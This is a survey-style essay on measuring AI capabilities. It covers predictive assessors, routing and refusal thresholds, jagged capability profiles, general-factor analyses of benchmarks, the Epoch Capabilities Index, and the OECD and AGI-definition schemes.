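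Ordinary item response theory cannot make predictions about a new item, because it learns an item's difficulty from results on that item. A variant from 1973, the linear logistic test model, gets around this by calculating difficulty from the item's features:

difficulty = w₁ × demand 1 + w₂ × demand 2 + …

The weights come from earlier results, so the model can predict success on an item that nobody has attempted. But it gives each test-taker a single ability, so it cannot represent one system that is good at law and another that is good at chemistry.

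Each ADeLe assessor needs thousands of results from the model it predicts. A single assessor trained on all 15 models had about the same average AUROC as the separate ones. It identified each model only by name, so it would have no information about a new one. In *100 instances is all you need* (2024), Pacchiardi and colleagues instead tested a new model on a small set of reference items and predicted its other results from patterns shared across earlier models' results. This saves a lot of testing, but the predictions depend on the earlier models, and the ADeLe supplement lists the method among those that work poorly on unfamiliar material.

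PredictaBoard, a 2025 benchmark from Pacchiardi and colleagues, scores a language model and its assessor as a pair. Suppose a hospital needs answers that are right at least 95% of the time. One model is right on 80% of queries, but its assessor can't tell which answers are right. Another is right on only 70%, but its assessor can identify a group of queries, 60% of the total, on which the model is right 98% of the time. The hospital could use the weaker model for that group, but could not safely use the stronger one at all. Prunty and colleagues make a similar argument about AI in the workplace. When failures follow a pattern, an organisation can plan human checks where they are needed, but when they are unpredictable, it must either check everything or accept risks it does not understand.

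### Adding tendencies to abilities

A system can also fail because of how it tends to behave. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* measures such tendencies, called propensities, and tests whether they improve predictions.

Take, for example, a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average ($15, compared with $10 and $5). An overcautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the long shot, so only systems in the middle succeed. The paper therefore gives each item an "ideal band" from a lower limit l to an upper limit u, and multiplies two logistic curves:

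P(success) = A / ((1 + e^(−a(θ − l))) × (1 + e^(−a(u − θ)))).

Here θ is the strength of the system's tendency and a is the steepness, which the method increases for narrow bands. The constant A makes the probability reach 100% in the middle of the band. In the gambling example, the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With a steepness of 1.65, a system at −1 would almost certainly choose well, a system at 1 would do so 54% of the time, and a system at 3 would do so 4% of the time. If u is infinite, so that too much of the tendency is never a problem, the formula becomes the usual one for abilities.

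The researchers wrote rubrics for four tendencies: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and willingness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4.1 used the rubrics to assign each item a band on a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers then pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other and measured how far each tendency moved. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and combining tendencies with abilities gave better predictions than using either alone.

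The experiment shows that tendencies can matter, but it was designed to make them matter. Because tendencies have little influence on results in typical datasets, the researchers deliberately altered the models' tendencies and wrote easy questions that models would rarely fail for lack of ability. Adding risk aversion to an assessor for chemistry questions would probably change very little. The gain could be larger for agents that spend money or decide when to ask for help.

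### Choosing a model and refusing a query

If a company has an assessor for each of several models, it can send each query to the model with the best predicted result, which is called routing. Routing can also take costs into account. Suppose a small model costs 1 cent per query and has a 92% chance of success, while a large one costs 20 cents and has a 96% chance. If a wrong answer costs the company $1, the expected total is 9 cents for the small model and 24 cents for the large one. If a wrong answer costs $10, the totals are 81 and 60 cents, so the large model is the better choice. The calculation uses the probabilities themselves, so calibration matters as much as ranking.

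Zhou and colleagues think their assessors would work well for routing, but they have not built a router. One obstacle is the computation needed to rate each new query. Their method calls GPT-4o 18 times per item, with up to 1,000 tokens per rating. The maximum total of 18,000 tokens is nine times the limit they set for most models' answers. The version with six inputs would need only five ratings, because one input, unguessability, needs no rubric. A company could also use a cheaper rater and accept somewhat worse predictions.

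*Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026), a report from the company SinapisAI, describes a working router that uses a different kind of capability profile. Each profile consists of a model's scores on groups of queries, with estimates for tests that nobody has run. The system can pick one model or have several contribute at different stages of a task. Across nine public benchmarks, it had the highest average score and the lowest average cost of the methods compared. On each benchmark, it cost 74% to 97% less per request than the best-scoring alternative. These results do not show how much the profiles contributed, because the system also relies on inexpensive models and on collaboration between them.

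An assessor can also flag queries that a model should not answer, so that a person can handle them. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer only when its chance of success is above 90%. The supplement cites *Reject before you run* (2022), in which a small language model predicted the failures of a larger one and screened out nearly half of them in advance.

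Refusing items with a low predicted chance of success can mean losing many correct answers. On familiar tasks, ADeLe's assessor gave GPT-4o at least a 90% chance of success on 5,615 of the 16,108 items. With a 90% threshold, GPT-4o would therefore refuse 65% of the items, including more than half of those it got right. The stronger o1 would refuse 45%. The threshold is also less reliable on new material. The assessor's calibration error for GPT-4o was 0.014 on familiar tasks and 0.058 on held-out benchmarks, and the error near the threshold could be larger than the average.

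### Matching AI systems to jobs

Prunty and colleagues match abilities to demands at the level of whole jobs. Many studies of AI and employment rely on experts' judgments of which tasks AI can do, or on data about what people already use it for. Prunty and colleagues argue that such estimates go out of date with each new generation of models. They prefer to ask workers what their own work requires, because workers know this better than they know AI and jobs change more slowly than models.

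The researchers surveyed 410 employees in six occupational fields about how important each of 18 capabilities was, relative to the others, for their work activities. Combining these weights with an AI system's capability levels gives a suitability score for an activity, a job or a whole organisation. The researchers would ideally have rated workplace tasks with the same rubrics they used for test items, but that would require either employees to rate examples of everything they do or a dataset of real tasks for a language model to rate, and for most jobs no such dataset exists.

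The weights show which capabilities matter most, but not how much of each the work requires. Suppose an activity depends 60% on memory and 40% on social understanding. System X has level 3 memory and level 4 social understanding, and system Y has levels 4 and 2. A weighted average gives X a score of 3.4 and Y a score of 3.2, so X looks more suitable. But if the work requires level 4 memory and level 2 social understanding, Y meets both requirements and X falls short on memory. If it requires only level 2 of each, both systems are good enough. The weights could be the same in both cases, so the cases can't be distinguished by any calculation based on them.

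Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't show whether a system meets a threshold. They recommend using the scores to decide where a pilot project is worthwhile, much as employers use aptitude tests to shortlist applicants who must still pass a probationary period.

The survey also found that different workplace activities rely on a shared core of capabilities. This makes the method easier to apply widely, but it limits what we can learn from the scores about particular jobs. The more similar the weights are, the closer the scores come to ranking AI systems in the same order for every job, as a single overall average would.

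## Uneven capabilities and the evidence for a general factor

If every AI system had the same relative strengths and weaknesses, then for any job, a capability profile would rank systems in the same order as one overall score. Researchers disagree about how close current models come to this. Many users find models jagged, meaning strong on some tasks and weak on others that look similar or easier. Yet a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the rest, as if a single general capability explained most of the differences between models.

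### What people mean by "jagged"

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. People use it for at least three things:

- Unevenness across abilities. A model might be excellent at mathematics and poor at reading diagrams.
- Unevenness across similar items. A model might solve a problem and then fail when somebody rewords it.
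- Unevenness relative to people. A model might solve problems that defeat most experts and fail at something most children can do.

A system can be uneven across abilities without being uneven across similar items. A pocket calculator, for example, can do arithmetic and little else, but it doesn't get one sum right and a similar one wrong.

A 2023 field experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues made the idea well known. Access to AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that appeared similar. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two a "jagged technological frontier". They measured people working with AI, so the worse results may partly reflect consultants trusting the AI when they shouldn't have.

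*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 *Nature* paper by some of the researchers who later developed ADeLe, studied how uneven models' abilities are relative to people's. Models failed more often on items that people find harder, but they also made mistakes on easy items, so users could not identify a range of easy questions on which to trust them completely. Newer models were less likely to avoid a question and more likely to give a plausible but wrong answer.

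Models have improved enormously since then, but they are still uneven. In "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems. A month later, in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects. This means the model's work was at least as good as a professional's on 41.3% of the projects and worse on the rest.

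The two results may come from different models, and they measure success differently. A laboratory can make thousands of attempts at a theorem and keep the one that passes a computer check. The Remote Labor Index includes the failures too. A client's wishes are also much harder to check automatically than a proof.

### A good average with hidden gaps

Gans offers a simple mathematical model of how an AI system can be good on average and still let its users down. Tasks lie along a line, and the system knows the right answer at certain points scattered along it. For any task between two known points, it has to estimate. The right answer drifts randomly from one point to the next, so an estimate is safest close to a known point. In a gap of length X, the expected squared error at distance d from one end is

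error = d × (X − d) / X.

This is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle. Its average over the whole gap is X/6.

Gans compares the known points to the supports of a bridge. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, for an average of 5 metres. Short spans make up 20% of the bridge's length and long spans 80%, so the average span a person is on, measured over the whole crossing, is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the known points are scattered completely at random, the average gap a user encounters is twice the ordinary average.

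Suppose an answer is worth 1 minus its error, and not using the AI is worth 0. Someone who judged the system by its average gap of 5 would expect an error of 5/6, or 0.83, and a gain of 0.17 per task. The true average error is 6.8/6, or 1.13, so a user who relies on the system for every task loses 0.13 per task. A user who can tell which tasks fall in short gaps, and uses the same system only for those, gains 0.67 on a fifth of the tasks, or 0.13 per task overall.

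If a better system has twice as many known points, the gaps shrink to 1 and 4. Every error halves, but 80% of tasks still fall in the longer gaps, so the system is as uneven as before in relative terms. Relying on it for everything now gains 0.43 per task. Knowing which gap a task falls in adds nothing, because the system is worth using even in the long gaps. If mistakes also become twice as harmful, perhaps because people use the system for more serious work, the original problem returns in full.

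The inspection paradox applies only if a benchmark gives short and long gaps equal weight. A benchmark made from a random sample of users' real tasks would include long gaps in the right proportion, so its average would be correct. But users can't tell from even a correct average which answers to trust, and that part of Gans's argument holds for any benchmark. Gans's model is theoretical, so its numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real system.

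*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) shows a similar pattern in small neural networks whose errors can be measured exactly. Each network was given a series of game boards and predicted the chances of three categories for the next board. The correct chances depended on a hidden setting that earlier boards had switched on or off. Across 60,000 ordinary test positions, the average error was less than a thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos had set for a pass. But on sequences built to test the networks' memory of the setting, the worst predictions were off by about 0.25 in total probability, as far off as if the network had the setting completely wrong.

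The networks most often misread boards close to the cutoff between two categories. These boards made up only 2.5% of one category, so errors on them barely affected the average. Tsiokos leaves open whether large models fail for the same reasons.

### Ways to measure jaggedness

Suppose a model scores 80% on a law test and 50% on a chemistry test. The model may be better at law, or the chemistry test may be harder. If other models also average 80% and 50%, this model's capabilities are even compared with theirs. If lawyers score 60% on the law test and chemists score 95% on the chemistry test, its capabilities are very uneven compared with those of human experts. Any measure of this unevenness, or jaggedness, needs a reference group, and different groups can give opposite answers.

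In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) looked at jaggedness in three ways. They asked 30 versions of 19 models for as many ideas as possible on each of 155 open-ended scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature. A model's turn ended when it gave an idea that was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one.

They compared these results with the models' scores on a similar test of general creativity. The two scores had a correlation of 0.76, and the trend line was

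scientific score = 0.46 × general score.

Anthropic's models did better on science than their general creativity would suggest, while OpenAI's seemed to level off. A model's distance from the line relating general to scientific creativity shows how uneven it is, but only relative to the other models. A weakness in science that every model shared would make the line less steep without moving any model away from it. Mathur and colleagues note that the slope could mean either that scientific creativity is harder or that their test of it is harder.

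Another measure of unevenness is the spread of a model's results across questions. Weak models consistently produced few ideas, while strong ones produced a few on some questions and many on others. Calculating the spread requires only one model's results on each item. However, the spread tends to grow as the average rises, because the number of ideas can't fall below zero. A model that ranges from 2 to 10 ideas and one that ranges from 12 to 60 are equally uneven in relative terms. On a test marked right or wrong, the spread is largest when a model gets half the items right, and it shrinks to zero as the model approaches 100%. A change in spread may therefore only reflect a change in the average. Some of the spread is also due to chance, and estimating how much requires repeated runs.

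Mathur and colleagues also compared fields of science. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on condensed-matter physics and less well on nanoscience, while a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest on neuroscience. Reading these results as capability profiles requires assuming that the questions in each field allow about the same number of good ideas, so comparing two models within one field is safer.

In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) chart AI scores next to human scores on several benchmarks. They warn that scores are not comparable across benchmarks, and one reason is that the human scores were set in different ways. On a test of medical diagnosis, the human score came from generalist physicians who could not use search engines or consult colleagues. For two other benchmarks, Margondai and colleagues set the human score at 100% because people do such tasks routinely.

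Whether AI agents or human experts score higher can depend on test conditions such as the time limit. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, earlier AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. A report that used only one time limit would have misled some users about whether agents or experts do better at these tasks.

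Another possible measure of unevenness is the difference between the highest and lowest levels in a model's ADeLe ability profile. ADeLe's scales are in principle comparable because they are tied to the share of people who could solve an item. But that link is only approximate, so a one-level difference between two abilities may come from the rubrics rather than the model.

### The case for a single number

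In the early 20th century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that a general ability, now called g, was responsible. In people, such a factor typically accounts for 40–50% of the variation in scores on a set of mental tests.

The pattern is stronger in AI. Epoch AI compared how models rank on more than a dozen benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics benchmark does.

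If this is right, most entries in a long capability profile repeat the same information with added noise. An overall score draws on all the results, so it is more precise than any single entry. It also takes less work to produce and avoids disputes about which 18 abilities to include.

Factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities behind many scores, provides more formal evidence. Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed results from HELM in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). Ilić used two public leaderboards in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), and published a revised analysis with Gignac in 2024. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applied principal component analysis, a closely related method, to newer benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically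 Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores collected by the company Artificial Analysis.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Factors | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić, Open LLM Leaderboard | 1,232 | 22 | 1 | 85% |
| Ilić, GLUE leaderboard | 88 | 10 | 1 | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% by the general factor |
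| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Those created since 2023 | 2 | About half by the first |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% |

### How far the analyses disagree

Ilić's result is stable across different sets of tests. When he estimated the general factor from ten randomly chosen tests and again from ten others, the two estimates correlated at 0.99 on average. But nearly all of the tests were multiple-choice subjects from MMLU, and for the main analysis he dropped any test on which more than a fifth of the models scored below 26%, roughly what guessing would score. Many of the models were also modified versions of the same few originals, such as Meta's Llama 2.

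In the revised analysis, Ilić and Gignac expected to find four separate abilities under the general one, but the data supported only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading. They suggest that AI's general factor is stronger than the human one partly because the benchmarks have many items, which reduces noise. When they used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.73 to 0.63, still above the 0.45–0.50 typical of people. They acknowledge that their tests were fairly similar to one another and that none measured spatial ability.

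Burnell and colleagues named their three factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. With only 29 models for 27 tasks, the fit statistics were poor, though a second method better suited to small samples found much the same factors. The factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so there could still be a general factor above them. The result therefore conflicts less with Ilić's than the number of factors suggests.

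Separating the three factors showed that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). These differences would partly cancel out in an overall average.

Epoch AI's second factor was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, hence the "Claudiness" in the title, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled them in using the results of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than it is.

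Combining models from different years can also create a general factor. New models do better than old ones on nearly everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will appear correlated. Krakauer tried to avoid this by analysing each period separately, with four benchmarks. The first factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer takes this as a sign of growing specialization, but stresses that the samples are too small to confirm it. Even four models with random scores would typically produce a first factor that explains around 60% of the variation.

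Krakauer also suggests reporting an effective number of dimensions:

dimensions = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²),

where each λ is the amount of variation that one factor explains. If one factor explains everything, the result is 1, and if five factors explain equal amounts, it is 5. For the 19 models in the table, it comes to about 1.2. This number describes how the models differ from one another, and it says nothing about how uneven any of them is.

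Epoch AI describes two explanations for why one factor might dominate, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, a single underlying ability drives performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look almost the same either way. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

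The difference between the deep and contingent versions matters most for unusual tasks, such as one that no developer has thought about. A model with a high general score should do well on such a task if the deep version is true, but its score is a poor guide to how it will do if the contingent version is true.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has built a public index on the assumption that one number is enough for many purposes. The index also makes it possible to compare models from different years, which have rarely been run on the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

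The method applies the two-parameter formula from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The software estimates all of these together. It can compare an old model with a new one even if they have no benchmark in common, by using other models that share benchmarks with each.

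The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end are weak evidence of its capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. Raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 capability points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

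On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single-number index accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models, although Ho and colleagues built it from the same scores. It also tracked METR's time horizons more closely than most individual benchmarks did.

Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do. Claude models did better than the index predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The choice of benchmarks probably favours mathematics and reasoning. The index also uses each benchmark's average score instead of results on individual items, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding information.

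Epoch AI adds that a specialized model can receive a low score despite being very capable in its field. A model's score can also shift slightly when new results for other models come in. Developers can inflate their models' scores by training them to do well on popular benchmarks.

The units are another difficulty. Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of each step comes from the statistical model's assumptions, as it does with IQ. The index can support the claim that one AI model is ahead of another, but claims about how much more capable it is depend on the curve chosen for the statistical model.

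Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which form a small capability profile. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model scoring 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does better on mathematics benchmarks than on others. But the two reference models are fixed at 130 and 150 in every field, so all fields appear to improve at the same overall pace. The indices therefore can't show whether AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in software engineering.

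### Why both sides can be right

The ADeLe Team replies that factor analysis works for people because human abilities have a stable structure and psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests. AI has neither advantage, because new models replace old ones every few months and the available benchmarks cover only some kinds of task. If nearly all models have an ability, or nearly all lack it, it creates no differences between them, so factor analysis can't find it. The team blames changing models and limited tests for the disagreement over whether there are one, two or three factors.

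The team also argues that it is inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that they are jagged. But its own point about shared abilities shows how a single factor and jagged models can go together. Consider these invented scores:

| | Mathematics | Coding | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Model Q | 70% | 60% | 20% |
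| Model R | 80% | 70% | 30% |
| Model S | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| Typical person | 30% | 20% | 95% |

Each model beats the one above it by 10 points on every test. One factor therefore explains 100% of the differences between the models, and a model's mathematics score is enough to work out the other two. Yet every model scores 50 points lower on visual puzzles than on mathematics, while the typical person scores 65 points higher. Factor analysis doesn't detect this because it starts by subtracting the models' average score on each test, which removes any weakness they all share.

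The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' results, so it would attribute the same weakness to the test and rate the visual puzzles as very hard, although almost any person can do them. A separate index for visual tasks would not reveal the weakness either, since each model does about as well on them as its general score predicts.

Adding a single model to the comparison can also change the number of factors, even though the other models' abilities stay the same. Suppose model T joins the other four models and scores 70% in mathematics, 60% in coding and 80% on visual puzzles. With T included, the first factor explains only 70% of the variation, and a second factor explains the rest.

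### When a profile adds information

One number is enough for someone who only wants to know which of models P to S is best. A profile would take more work and give the same ranking. The high correlations between real benchmarks suggest that a single number is often a reasonable approximation, especially for models released years apart.

A profile is more useful for choosing between models with similar overall scores, because the general factor doesn't separate them. Models Q and T have identical scores in mathematics and coding but are 60 points apart on visual puzzles. Claude and Gemini are a real example, with contrasting results on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench. A relative profile, which shows only where each model does better or worse than its overall score predicts, is enough for this purpose.

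Models with different strengths can also be combined. Mathur and colleagues found that groups of models produced more scientific ideas than any single model, although some of the groups also used more computation. Choosing or combining models can make up for a weakness only if at least one of them doesn't have it. No choice or combination of models P to S would raise performance on the visual puzzles to a human level.

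An organisation deciding whether to use AI for a task at all needs to know which weaknesses all models share. A relative profile doesn't show these because it only compares models with each other, so the profile needs an external scale, such as human scores or ADeLe's rubrics. It also has to cover the abilities the task requires. ADeLe's current scales don't cover images, so an ADeLe profile would miss the problem with visual puzzles, just as the general index does.

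A general index and an ability profile both summarise many results, so they show little about unevenness across similar items. A model with a 50% chance of success at a given difficulty level might fail every item of one type or fail at random. Distinguishing these cases requires item-level records, repeated runs and reworded versions of the same question.

The ADeLe experiments do not show how much a profile improves predictions over a general index, because they compared demand levels only with text-based predictors and other rating schemes. The two approaches also need different data. A general index can predict a model's score on a benchmark only after other models have been tested on it, because their results determine the benchmark's difficulty and slope. An assessor that uses demand levels needs ratings of the new items and the model's own record on earlier ones. For a popular benchmark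 with results from dozens of models, the index is likely to require less work. A company with its own new task usually has no such results, so it would have to rate the task's demands or run some trials first.

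## Capability profiles set by expert judgement or human norms

ADeLe's items consist only of text, and many abilities that matter outside text have no good test. Some profile schemes therefore use expert judgement or human norms instead of starting from annotated items. The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation behind the PISA school tests, asks experts to place current AI on written scales. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, and many co-authors score models on abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence. Google DeepMind proposes comparing AI systems' performance with that of humans.

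### The OECD's expert ratings

The OECD released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The indicators cover nine abilities, each with a five-level scale. Level 1 describes problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 describes AI that matches every aspect of the human ability. Thirty-two experts wrote the technical chapters, and another 25 reviewed them. The ratings below, from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, describe the best systems of November 2024.

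| Ability | Level | Main weaknesses the experts named |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Analytical reasoning, made-up facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Social perception, no sense of identity |
| Problem solving | 2 | Brittle answers to problems in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | Intention, self-assessment, adaptability |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Using unfamiliar information, judging its own knowledge |
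| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Learning from interaction with the world |
| Vision | 3 | Large changes in lighting or in the objects shown |
| Manipulation | 2 | Cluttered and changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Tasks with several steps, working with people |

To earn a level, a system has to show most of the abilities described at that level, consistently and reliably. But the nine ratings do not all belong to the same system. Creativity gets a 3 because of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that found surprising strategies, while the experts put typical language models at level 2. The manipulation rating is based on robotic arms in factories. Because the table describes the whole field, it can't help anyone choose between two models.

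The ratings also make AI's capabilities look more even than they are. The experts put what AI could already do at the bottom of each scale and what it could not yet do at the top, so current systems were likely to land near the middle of every scale. Level 3 in vision and level 3 in language are not equally impressive in any measurable sense. The scales are also inconsistent about how hard it will be to stop models from making things up. One places the ability of models to evaluate their knowledge critically at level 3, while another places a fix for hallucinations only at level 5.

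The evidence behind the ratings varies a lot. For vision, the OECD's experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half of the sample performed at level 2 and only three applications at level 4. For memory, the expert judged systems by the kinds of information their design lets them store, retrieve and learn. The metacognition scale came from two of ADeLe's researchers, who estimated the demands of questions from three benchmarks and compared language models' performance with those demands. The ADeLe Team objects that the OECD's experts assign levels without using experimental results, which is a fair description of the memory scale but not of the metacognition or vision scales.

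### A percentage for general intelligence

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base their measure on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of factor analysis of human test scores. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities to AI and gave each a maximum of 10 points, so the total score is a percentage.

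| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Each ability's score is the sum of the points for narrower abilities. GPT-5's 7 points for reasoning come from full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know, plus 2 of the 4 points for induction. It scored nothing for adaptation, which is working out an unstated rule from feedback, as in a card-sorting test where the examiner says only whether each card is in the right pile.

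The scheme describes tasks and gives examples rather than fixing a set of items. Anyone can try the tasks on a model and grade the results by hand, using whatever tests are best at the time. This makes the scheme harder to game than a published benchmark, but it leaves a lot to the grader's judgement. Harsher grading of GPT-5's induction would lower its score by 2 points, and more generous grading would raise it by 2. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and newer models have long overtaken both.

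### Google DeepMind's comparison with people

Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, released in March 2026, divides AGI into ten cognitive dimensions for testing, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese article about competing definitions of AGI. The ADeLe Team describes the framework as similar to the scheme by Hendrycks and colleagues but better grounded.

In this framework, a system's level comes from comparing it with people. In a chapter for the OECD, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo distinguish criterion-referenced results, which are absolute measures (14 out of 20 correct), from norm-referenced results, which compare the system with a reference group ("better than 70% of adults"). The OECD's levels and the points in "A Definition of AGI" are criterion-referenced, because the grader checks a system against a written description. People wrote those descriptions with human abilities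 in mind, so human performance still shapes both the levels and the points.

### One model's memory in three reports

All three schemes include memory, but they would describe the memory of GPT-4 quite differently.

| Scheme | Report on GPT-4's memory |
|---|---|
| OECD | Level 3 of 5 for knowledge, learning and memory |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 2/10 for working memory, 0/10 for storing long-term memories, 4/10 for retrieving them |
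| Google DeepMind | How its results on memory tests compare with people's |

The OECD rates language models as a group, and its description of level 3 says that such systems can't learn in real time. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-4, and their profile gives it a separate score of zero. The OECD combines real-time learning with general knowledge, where GPT-4 was strong, and gives a rating of 3. A reader who saw only the numbers would think the two groups of experts disagreed about the model.

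How a model compares with people would depend on the test. Suppose the test-takers read 20 pairs of unrelated words. If they have to recall the pairs a minute later, a model that still has the list in its context might get all 20 right and beat nearly everyone. But a model that keeps nothing between sessions would score zero, below nearly everyone, if the recall test came in a new session the next day.

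### Whether human categories fit machines

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory separates abilities because people who are good at one are not always good at another. The abilities of AI systems may divide up differently. People can't swap their memory for a better one, for example, but developers can give a model a longer context, a search engine or a file of notes.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they make models look more general than they are. They say that putting everything into a model's context is expensive and can't support tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. They also say that search can retrieve facts but doesn't give a model its own lasting memory.

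A model's score can depend heavily on where an evaluator draws the line between the model and its software, as results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in an unfamiliar environment where it must discover the goal and the rules. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. 吴 argues that the lower score is closer to the ability of the model alone and that the higher one describes a complete, optimised system. The higher score is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use Astra, as long as the software they plan to use also preserves its reasoning. Tests designed for people give no guidance on where to draw the line, because their designers never had to separate a person from their memory.

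Some human tests also seem to matter little for a machine. The speed category, which includes drawing circles with a mouse, counts as much as the ability to store memories. Even the experts who wrote the OECD's creativity scale say machine creativity may ultimately need different dimensions from human creativity.

The main defence of using human categories is that there is no obvious alternative. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* adds that human abilities are relatively fixed, so scales based on them will stay informative as AI changes. Human categories are also the natural choice for comparing AI with workers. The case for them is weaker if the aim is to explain why a model fails, because the cause may be something no human test measures, such as how software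 shortens a long conversation.

### Which humans to compare with

An advantage of a human norm over a ranking of models is that it doesn't change when someone releases a better model, but it does depend on which people take the test. Suppose a model scores 70 on a test where adults average 60, with a standard deviation of 10. If the scores follow a bell curve, the model beats about 84% of adults. If university graduates average 75 with the same standard deviation, it beats only about 31% of them.

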